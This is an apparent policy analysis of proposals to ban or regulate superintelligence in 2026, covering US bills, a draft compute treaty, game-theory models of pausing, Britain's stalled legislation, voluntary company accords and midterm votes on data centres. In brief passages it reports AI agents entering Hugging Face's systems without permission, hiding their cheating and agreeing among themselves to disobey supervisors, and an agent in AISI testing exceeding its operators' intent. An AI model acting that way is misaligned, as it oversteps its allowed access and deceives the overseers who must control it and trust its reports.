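| Crowell & Moring, 18 November | AI that can speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission or keep running when people try to stop it, "among other criteria" |

The first version comes from *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar published before they introduced the bill. The second, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, accompanied the bill. Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity, as does Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Crowell & Moring's list seems to describe another part of the bill, a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these characteristics as the ability to help design weapons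 of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify the system's own functions.

### Would existing models be illegal?

Under the first version, today's best models might well qualify. They match an ordinary adult at translation, programming, legal research and many other mental tasks, which is arguably "a broad range". Far fewer tasks count if the comparison is with the best human in each field, and the summary doesn't specify which humans it means.

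The version of 23 September is harder to meet, because a model must exceed people and do so in most domains. But "most" depends on how a regulator divides human thinking into domains, and that choice could determine whether a developer faces prison. A model would be more likely to meet the definition if the list counted every academic subject separately than if it had more entries for practical judgement, such as raising a child or running a restaurant.

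The test of whether AI could disempower humanity avoids this problem, but nobody can safely run it. Regulators would have to infer the answer from an AI's narrower abilities, which is presumably why the bill also bans the precursors.

Existing systems already do several of those things. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems without permission. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents also tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors. Companies use AI in their own research. Even an ordinary chatbot can deceive people if asked to bluff in a game.

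Read literally, the precursor ban could affect models already on sale, although Casar says the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems. The sponsors say the department would supervise the "removal" of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to fix a model instead of destroying it. But a company probably couldn't remove a general ability such as deception, because the skills that help a model explain things to people also help it mislead them. The bill would be clearer if it set a threshold for each precursor, such as how much a model's help may raise a novice's chance of making a pathogen.

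Khanna, a co-sponsor, plans a separate, narrower bill, according to Crowell & Moring. It would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place. This ban would also need a dividing line, in this case for how much human control is enough, because an engineer who accepts a model's suggestions for improving its successor still has some control.

The ban bill remained in committee, and Sanders was still arguing for it in the Senate at the start of December. Some employees of AI companies support it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told the Los Angeles Times that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't play such games. Trump would probably veto a ban. He told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar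 Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

### The campaigns for a halt

The bill followed several years of campaigning. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people, including Elon Musk, signed. The leading laboratories didn't pause, and Musk announced his own AI company that July.

In October 2025 the institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which asks for a prohibition instead of a short pause. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most prominent researchers, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In the institute's poll, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop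 superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*).

The statement is less specific than the Sanders–Casar bill. It has no definition, regulator or method for measuring consensus, which probably made it easier for people with different views to sign. But it specifies when the prohibition should end. The bill's ban is permanent, so Congress would have to pass another law to lift it even if scientists solved the safety problem.

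ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, according to Pinsent Masons. In December 2026 a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign, costing at least $1 million, to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and is also worried about superintelligence, praised Sanders and Casar but wanted "a more measured approach".

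### What a treaty would limit

Steinhauser does want Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for a halt, published one of the most detailed drafts of such a deal in November 2025.

Their agreement would start with a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Developers could carry out runs between 10^22 and 10^24 if they declared them and accepted monitoring. The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk, so the ban would cover every new model above the EU's threshold. People could keep using existing models, as long as they didn't train them much further.

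To enforce the limit, governments would need to know where the chips are. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility, open to monitoring. The reason for such a low number becomes clear from the arithmetic. At each chip's peak of about 10^15 operations a second, a cluster of 16 would take:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15) = 62.5 million seconds, or about two years

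Counting would begin at the factories, because very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Inspectors would trace the chips to their buyers and compare the records with what they found in data centres. Suppose the records show that a country has received 100,000 chips, and inspectors find 98,000 in use and proof that 1,500 have been scrapped. The missing 500 could perform 10^24 operations in about 23 days at peak speed. Inspectors could therefore account for 99.5% of the chips and still miss enough to break the treaty within a month or two.

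Inspectors would also have to check what the declared chips were doing. They might look at power use and the connections between chips, or repeat part of a declared job to see whether it gave the same result. The hard part would be doing this without exposing trade secrets or military information.

The draft also restricts research that would make superintelligence easier to build or the treaty harder to verify. Otherwise, better algorithms would gradually make the limit useless. But this is the most intrusive part of the proposal, because governments would police what scientists study, and a few researchers with a new idea are much harder to spot than a data centre.

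If members had credible evidence of a breach, they could respond with measures such as sanctions or, as a last resort, sabotage or military force to disable the facility. The threat might deter a small country. Carrying it out against the United States or China, both nuclear powers, could start the kind of war that the treaty was partly meant to prevent. The more realistic penalty for either country is that the other would start training again.

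### How far nuclear inspection is a model

The International Atomic Energy Agency already does something similar with uranium and plutonium. Countries declare their material, and the agency's inspectors measure it, seal it, monitor it with cameras and look for discrepancies. The agency treats 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount a country would need for a first bomb. AI chips share some of the features that make this monitoring possible, since they come from a few factories and a large data centre needs a lot of electricity.

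But the number of operations needed for a given AI ability falls every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't. Uranium enrichment also leaves particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth, whereas a computer looks the same after a forbidden training run as before it. Anyone can copy the resulting model, which fits on a small device. And data centres have far more ordinary customers than enrichment plants, so inspectors would have to find forbidden work among a huge amount of legal work on the same chips.

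The nuclear record is mixed even without these problems. Inspectors missed much of Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The agency mainly works to stop countries without nuclear weapons from getting them, and it has much less authority over the established nuclear powers.

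American and Soviet arms control may be a better comparison for a deal between Washington and Beijing. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each side inspected the other's bases and watched missiles being destroyed. The agreement could work without trust between the two rivals, though both had to want it. Training runs are also much harder to count than missiles.

### When a country would prefer a halt

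Critics of a moratorium often argue that no country would want to stop first. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute's warning that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". They use game theory to ask whether this is always true. In their model, each country either races or pauses, and it can win safely, lose safely or suffer a catastrophe along with its rival. They assume racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

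A simplified version shows how the argument works. Countries A and B are equally advanced. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs both of them *C*. Each country that races adds a separate 15% risk. If only one races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely later. A's expected payoffs are then:

- both pause: 0.5
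- A races alone: 0.85 − 0.15*C*
- B races alone: −0.15*C*
- both race: (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.5) − (1 − 0.85 × 0.85) × *C*, or about 0.36 − 0.28*C*

The table gives A's payoff for three values of *C*. B's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| A's choice | B's choice | *C* = 1 | *C* = 2.5 | *C* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race | Pause | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
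| Pause | Race | −0.15 | −0.38 | −0.75 |
| Race | Race | 0.08 | −0.33 | −1.03 |

If a catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good (*C* = 1), A does better by racing whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 0.08, although each would have got 0.50 from a mutual pause. At *C* = 2.5, A does better by pausing if B pauses and by racing if B races, so the result depends on whether each trusts the other to pause. At *C* = 5, A does better by pausing even if B races, because a second racer would add more danger than the chance of winning is worth. The first case changes to the second at about *C* = 2.3, and the second to the third at about 2.8.

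Inspections would help most in the middle case. When *C* is 1, a country that can cheat secretly has good reason to, and a treaty would need penalties large enough to remove the gain from cheating. When *C* is 5, neither country needs much persuading to comply.

The result depends heavily on the 15% risk. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. Those percentages measure how many researchers were worried, so turning them into a probability takes judgement. Roussel and colleagues also note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. At a 5% risk, even if its rival had paused, A would pause only if a catastrophe were at least nine times as bad as winning is good.

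The gap between winning and losing also matters. If the loser shared some of the benefits and still got 0.3, the first change would come at 1.3 instead of 2.3. A country that feared domination less would find it easier to stop.

Another problem is that, in the full model, a leading country worried about catastrophe may pause while a country that is behind races to catch up. Trump says that the United States is ahead of China "by a lot". If he is right, an American pause might tempt China to use the time to close the gap, unless China is just as worried about losing control.

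Roussel and colleagues treat a pause as temporary, after which a country could still win safely. Their model is therefore a stronger argument for the Statement on Superintelligence than for the permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill, under which neither country would ever collect the prize. Governments also act on how dangerous they think AI is. The paper cites expert statements and opinion polls as evidence that this fear is rising, but the leaders who would have to sign a treaty may think differently. Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax", according to WLRN, and says that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Someone with those beliefs would race, because they would see a small *C* and a very large prize.

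The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement. Roussel and colleagues show that a moratorium can be in a country's interest but accept that the scope for one currently looks limited, which is a more modest conclusion than the paper's title suggests.

### The US–China dialogue

The Sanders–Casar bill appeared during Xi's state visit to Washington. Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi on limits, and Khanna called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". On 25 September the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

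Common Dreams reported that Trump had said earlier that week that his government would write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. The American name for the talks therefore doesn't mean that they are about AI beyond human ability.

A channel for incidents could still be useful. If an escaped agent attacked a Chinese power company from American servers, officials could explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But such a channel requires much less of either country than limits on training or visits to data centres. The next exchange was due by November. AP's long account of AI policy on 4 December mentions no agreement from the dialogue, though the account was mainly about Congress.

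### The case against a ban

The strongest objection to a ban is that a safe superintelligence could do an enormous amount of good. If a ban delayed cures for cancer or dementia by ten years, millions of people would die who could have been saved. Supporters reply that narrower AI can help medical research without outperforming people at everything, and Casar says he is excited about medical breakthroughs. That answers part of the objection, but the bill would also pause advanced models well short of superintelligence until a new department wrote its rules, and those models might include some of the best research tools. A permanent ban is especially hard to defend against this objection. A ban that lasted until there was evidence of safety, as in the Statement on Superintelligence, would keep most of the protection and lose fewer of the benefits.

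A ban might also restrain only the developers who obey it. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) calls a prohibition futile and dangerous. If careful companies stopped, work could move to secret laboratories or countries with weaker rules. Supporters can reply that frontier training still needs thousands of scarce chips, so a ban could slow development considerably without catching everyone. This reply is good for now, but it weakens as algorithms improve, and it depends on other countries controlling their chips too. Without an agreement abroad, an American ban would give the United States some protection from its own companies but not from foreign ones.

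The objection about power is harder to answer. Officials who can approve every advanced model, seize a company's assets and order systems destroyed could favour friends or punish critics. Under a treaty, the United States and China would control most of the world's computing power, and poorer countries might have to ask them for permission to build anything new. A government that broke the treaty and succeeded in building superintelligence would be the only one to have it.

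Supporters answer that a race also concentrates power in whichever company or country wins it. They are right that leaving AI alone doesn't protect against domination, but that doesn't make the proposed department safe. Its powers would need strong limits, such as quick appeals to a court and a public explanation for each decision. The sponsors' summaries describe a board of independent experts that would only advise the department.

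## Promises instead of laws: Britain's delayed bill and the White House accord

Britain and the White House have both relied mainly on promises from AI companies. The British government said in 2024 that it would make binding rules for the most powerful models, but by December 2026 it had not introduced a bill. In the United States, six companies signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026, but the government has no power to enforce it.

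### The bill that Labour promised

Britain's previous, Conservative government chose voluntary arrangements because they were quick. A government witness told MPs in 2023 that every country would eventually have to legislate, but that passing a law took about a year and the next models would arrive within six months, according to a UK Parliament transcript. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, companies agreed to submit new models to Britain's AI Safety Institute for testing, according to Professional Security's *MPs on AI*. The institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025.

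In its 2024 manifesto, Labour committed to "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). After winning the election, it used weaker words in the King's Speech, which announces a government's planned laws, saying it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation".

Ministers were expected to have a draft bill ready by the end of 2024, but none appeared, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*. The government repeated its commitment in June 2025, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*, but by September it had not published even a consultation. That month Peter Kyle, who had promised to make companies' voluntary commitments mandatory, left the post of technology secretary. News of a coming consultation followed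 late that autumn, but the consultation had not appeared by the following spring, according to Computer Weekly.

The official reasoning also changed. In April 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, argued in a written answer to Parliament that AI has so many uses that existing regulators should supervise the vast majority of systems at the point of use (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). This is a reasonable argument against a general AI law, but Labour had promised a narrow law for a handful of companies. A hospital regulator that checks how doctors use a model can't check how the developer contained it during training.

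In July Narayan told Parliament that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The summer's incidents didn't lead to a bill either. In his 7 September statement, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other to respond to incidents involving AI agents. He said that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. If so, the companies already knew how to prevent them, but no British law required them to.

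Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the British government was still struggling in October to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

### Testing without legal powers

AISI tests models before and after release, but only with the developers' consent. It had tested more than 30 by April 2026. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, AISI has no statutory power, and British regulators can neither test an AI system before its release nor stop a release they consider too dangerous.

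Suppose AISI finds that a new model gives useful help with making a pathogen, but the developer believes its filters are good enough. AISI can explain its findings to the company and warn ministers, but the company can still release the model. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies this as one weakness of voluntary cooperation. The others are that AISI has no guarantee of seeing a model before release or of hearing about incidents.

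According to Computer Weekly, another committee of MPs was already worried in 2024 by reports that some developers had not let the institute see their models. The committee wanted the government to name any company that refused access.

Testing was interrupted again in 2026, this time because the Trump administration blocked testers outside the United States from seeing some frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. AISI had resumed testing by 12 October, when Narayan said that its work included Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A British law probably would not have helped, since the EU, which has stronger legal powers, also waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos.

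People who want a regulator disagree about whether AISI should become one. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, proposed giving AISI the power to set and enforce standards. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that this would threaten AISI's standing as a trusted technical body. The business committee also wants a separate regulator.

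A regulator separate from AISI seems the better choice. Engineers may be franker with testers who can't fine their employer, though only if the law limits what those testers must pass on. AISI also had an incident in 2026 in which an agent it was testing went beyond what its operators intended. AISI stopped the work, investigated and published the results, but a separate regulator could check AISI's containment as well as the companies'.

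### Three demands from Parliament

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can displace, subvert or otherwise defeat the human authorities responsible. Unlike the Sanders–Casar bill, this definition avoids the difficulty of determining how many tasks an AI does better than people. But officials would still have to judge, before an AI was built, whether it could defeat them, so the bill also provides for monitoring and restricting "precursors".

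Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and seek an international agreement. They came from several parties (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*) but were a small minority of Parliament, and the government said the bill was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the bill's next debate for 13 November. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and this one was unlikely to get much further without the government's backing, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

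Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which on 14 September called for a much broader law. Its members were concerned about discrimination, privacy, people's ability to challenge decisions, and how developers design their models. They wanted a single regulator and heavier duties for riskier systems. The law firm Brabners doubts that one regulator could know enough about every industry (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026, *AI & Human Rights*). The government was due to reply to the committee by 14 November.

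The business committee's proposal, published on 18 November, is closer to what Labour originally promised. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, a new regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and tests, block a release, and suspend a service whose risks the company couldn't control. These powers would apply during development, so they would cover a model that a company used only internally, such as the main one in the Hugging Face intrusion.

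### Britain's position in December 2026

Burnham took a more urgent tone on 30 November, when he told a committee of senior MPs that AI was approaching a "tipping point". AISI's directors had written to him that AI systems might soon improve themselves with little human involvement. They said current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and there was no reliable evidence that those techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

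Burnham's response was mainly diplomatic. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out these plans but includes no bill to regulate frontier developers.

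It does include the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services such as hospitals and power companies to protect themselves and report serious attacks within 24 hours. In October, Narayan was considering adding AI incidents and near misses to that bill, and Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that the duty might fall only on the victims. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that she saw "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in his plans. The November announcement doesn't address her objection.

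Britain does spend much more than the United States on understanding the technology. AISI's annual budget is about eight times the roughly $10 million its American counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But G20 leaders won't meet in Manchester until November 2027, 40 months after the King's Speech that first promised a law.

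### What the companies promised in the White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is dated 29 September 2026 and subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The companies promised four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length.

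| Layer | What each company promised | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Which capabilities are too dangerous, and which safeguards are enough |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | The team's size and authority |
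| Outside auditor or evaluator | To have someone independent assess whether the controls work as intended | Whom to hire and which methods to accept |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and oversee repairs | What to do when the reports are bad |

The first promise covers training, so it applies to the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face intrusion and is broader in this respect than laws whose main duties begin when a company releases a model. The third is weaker than it may sound, because an auditor who checks whether controls operate "as intended" judges them against the company's own intentions, and the company chooses and presumably pays the auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, though the companies agreed to meet and develop standards.

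The auditors report to the company's board. None of the four promises requires a company to publish their findings or send them to the government, so a company could break the accord without anyone outside it knowing.

The accord provides no penalty for a company that breaks it, even if outsiders find out. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke it might still face legal trouble. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company's safety promises deceived the public, and a state attorney general could make a similar argument about the accord. Deception would be easier to prove if the company had hired no auditor than if it had hired a lenient one.

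The signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. Two weeks earlier, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and Common Cause had asked senators to do so immediately. It welcomed the companies' recent commitments to openness, but warned that such commitments go "only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

### How well companies kept earlier promises

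The accord resembles a set of promises that the Biden White House obtained in 2023. Seven companies signed that July, eight more in September and Apple a year later. They made eight commitments, including testing models before release, protecting unreleased model weights, telling the public about their systems' limits and developing ways to label AI-generated content.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and applied it to what all 16 companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The other five must therefore have averaged about 54% on that commitment:

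(16 × 17%) ÷ 5 ≈ 54%

These scores measure public evidence of compliance. A company may protect its weights well without describing how, and some secrecy about security is sensible. But when a company discloses nothing, the public can't tell whether it has done anything, and so can't rely on the promise. The scores also don't show how much the companies would have done without signing.

In May 2024, 16 companies made more specific promises at a summit in Seoul, and a few others joined later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to state the level at which a severe risk became intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below that level.

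In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve frameworks that companies published after the summit. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so even the highest-scoring company could have improved a good deal by adopting its rivals' practices.

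The criteria were stricter than the Seoul text, so a score of 35% doesn't mean that a company broke 65% of its promises. However, Stelling and colleagues found that companies generally hadn't set measurable limits on acceptable risk or specified which capabilities would make them pause development. Both gaps weaken the central promise at Seoul, because without clear limits nobody can tell whether a company has exceeded them.

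### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made one of the clearest promises of this kind in the safety policy it first published in 2023, under which it would pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. It replaced that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, even if its safeguards were inadequate. In exchange, Anthropic promised regular reports on its models' risks and a published plan for improving safety.

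Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone might make the world less safe. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose influence and the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

The argument could be right, but it depends on Anthropic being more careful than the companies that would overtake it. Every developer can believe that about itself, and if they all act on it, nobody pauses. The exception also applies when the race is close, which is when a company is most tempted to neglect safety. It is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed and which have no exception for companies without a lead. California's SB 53 wouldn't have prevented the change, since it lets developers loosen their own frameworks.

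In Anthropic's defence, a pledge that a company no longer intends to keep falsely reassures the public, so it was better to withdraw it openly. Its chief executive, Amodei, has also asked for rules that would bind his rivals. In a November 2026 essay, he proposed principles for legislation that included testing, audits, independent evaluators and ways to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. A law covering every leading developer would remove much of Anthropic's reason for the exception, at least with respect to American competitors.

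### Speed, expertise and competition

Voluntary rules have advantages. AISI was testing models before Parliament could have passed a bill, and companies can change a test in weeks if they find it misses something. Companies also employ most of the people who understand these systems, and may share more with a government that isn't preparing a case against them.

These advantages don't all count against legislation. The Tony Blair Institute proposes a narrow law that leaves thresholds, tests and reporting formats to a competent authority, which could update them without returning to Parliament. Speed was a good reason to prefer promises in 2023, when new models were due within months, but it doesn't explain why Britain still had no bill three years later.

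The case against relying on promises is that keeping them takes money and time, and a company that breaks them can get ahead. A company that spends an extra month on testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Even a company that wants to be careful may then loosen its promises, as Anthropic did. In evidence to the business committee, former employees described commercial pressures and contract terms that discourage staff from raising concerns. Developers told the same MPs that they wouldn't release unsafe models, but each company applies its own threshold and judges its own compliance.

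Competition doesn't always have this effect. Business customers may prefer a supplier with a good safety record, and a serious accident at one company could hurt the whole industry. But customers can reward only the precautions they can see, so their preferences give companies more reason to publish test results than to protect model weights or contain internal experiments.

### Evidence that would help to settle it

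The most useful evidence would come from promises that put a company at a commercial disadvantage. If competition weakens these promises, companies should loosen their frameworks soon after a rival releases a better model, and shorten their tests when they are behind their rivals. Researchers could check this by comparing the date of every change to the published frameworks with the dates of major releases. One change at Anthropic is not enough to establish a pattern.

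AISI could help by publishing how many frontier models each company released, how many of those AISI tested before release, and how many days it had to test them. Testing "more than 30" models is impressive if companies released 35 in that time, but much less so if they released 100.

The accord's effect will be easier to see in board committees than in audits. Illinois will require large developers to have audits from January 2028, so a company that hires an auditor in late 2027 may just be preparing for the law. None of the three state laws specifically requires an independent board committee, so if all six companies appoint one and give it real authority, the accord is more likely to be the reason.

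Incidents would also provide evidence about voluntary disclosure, because investigators can compare what companies volunteered with what they disclosed when compelled. If California's lawsuit reveals serious failures that OpenAI had not disclosed, that would be strong evidence against relying on voluntary disclosure. A legal duty to report may not be enough either, since companies must report incidents to the European Commission and it still learned of some from the press.

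## What voters debated in the 2026 midterm elections

AI was a prominent issue in the US elections of 3 November 2026, when Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. The campaigns are therefore a good test of whether the public debates proposed AI laws. Candidates and residents argued in detail about data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. Far fewer argued about audits, licences or other rules for the models themselves.

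### How many voters cared

In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, as Nazzaro and Frazin reported in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. The question covered AI and data centres together, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Many more voters cited government corruption and the cost of living. CBS News (2026) found that roughly nine in ten considered each a major factor.

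Every month Gallup (2026) asks a sample of American adults, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In September only 1% gave answers that Gallup classed as "advancement of computers/technology", up from less than half a percent in July.

Both results can be right because the questions are very different. Exit pollsters name the issue, and voters can call as many issues "major" as they like. Gallup offers no list, so people have to think of AI themselves. They can give more than one answer (July's answers added up to 133%), so they could name AI as well as the economy.

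Other issues also score lower when a survey question doesn't mention them. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports how many registered voters called each of 16 issues very important to their vote. The table compares some of those figures, from a survey that ended on 4 October, with Gallup's for September.

| Issue | Very important to their vote (Pew) | Named as the most important problem (Gallup) |
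|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 68% | 3% |
| Education | 62% | 1% |
| Immigration | 59% | 10% |
| AI (Gallup: computers and technology) | 44% | 1% |
| Environment and climate | 41% | 1% |

Education scores 62% on Pew's list but 1% on Gallup's question, so a very low Gallup score shows that few people think of an issue first, not that they are indifferent to it. AI came eleventh on Pew's list, well behind the economy at 84%.

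Pew's figure is lower than the 56% in the exit poll, perhaps partly because Pew asked about AI without mentioning data centres. In the exit poll, a voter who worried only about electricity bills could call the issue a major factor. The two polls also surveyed different people at different times.

Gallup interviews all adults, not only voters, but this can explain only a little of the gap. If half of adults voted and no non-voter mentioned technology, still only 2% of voters would have mentioned it.

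How Gallup sorts its answers matters more, because it has no heading for AI. It might count a worry about losing work to AI under unemployment, and anger at technology billionaires under the gap between rich and poor. In July, unemployment, the gap between rich and poor, the environment and "other non-economic" problems added up to about 8%, and only some of those answers can have been about AI. Another 11% named the cost of living, which could include electricity bills that people blame on data centres.

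AI therefore mattered to many voters once someone raised it, but few put it first. When CBS asked voters to choose their most important issue from a list, the economy ranked first, followed by the state of democracy. CBS News (2026), a later account of how the Democrats won, covers the economy, Trump, tariffs, immigration and the war with Iran, but doesn't mention AI.

### The votes on data centres

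Voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centres. They sided against the industry in all but one, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings before the city could approve large industrial projects. In April, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed only five such measures for the whole year.

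Other trackers give slightly different totals, with 44 measures in Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026) and 45 in Engadget. The figure of 40 out of 41 includes a few votes that weren't on restrictions, such as one in Monroeville, Ohio, where 87% of voters rejected an advisory proposal to allow data centres.

Ohio had 21 of the measures. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) lists their contents and results, including these:

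- Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power, with 79% in favour.
- Perry will make developers who want tax incentives post a bond to back their promises about jobs and tax revenue. This passed with 87%.
- Grove City will hold a citywide vote on any development that covers at least 50 acres or needs very large amounts of power or water. This passed with 54.6%.
- Urbana removed its mayor and Piqua removed three city commissioners.

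In Kansas, voters approved a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Ohio didn't vote on a statewide ban, and campaigners there were still collecting signatures for one.

These are specific rules with thresholds and penalties, and residents helped write some of them. Unlike the White House accord, Perry's bond gives developers something to lose if they break their promises. Ordinary voters can evidently handle technical regulation when they know what it would change.

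Many of the measures reached the ballot because opponents had organised petitions, so the 40 results aren't a sample of national opinion. But opposition extends beyond those places. In the NBC exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

A ban like Sunbury's could keep out a cluster large enough to train a frontier model. As a rough guide, an Nvidia H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts once its server and cooling are included:

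25,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 18,000 chips

That is slightly more than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. But the company can build its cluster somewhere else. CNA's *AI data center boom faces backlash at US ballot box* (2026) reports that Baron Fung of the research firm Dell'Oro Group expects developers to move some projects. It also reports that US capacity under construction grew 48% in the first half of 2026. The town's vote can decide whether a company trains a model there, but not how the company tests the model or what it must report.

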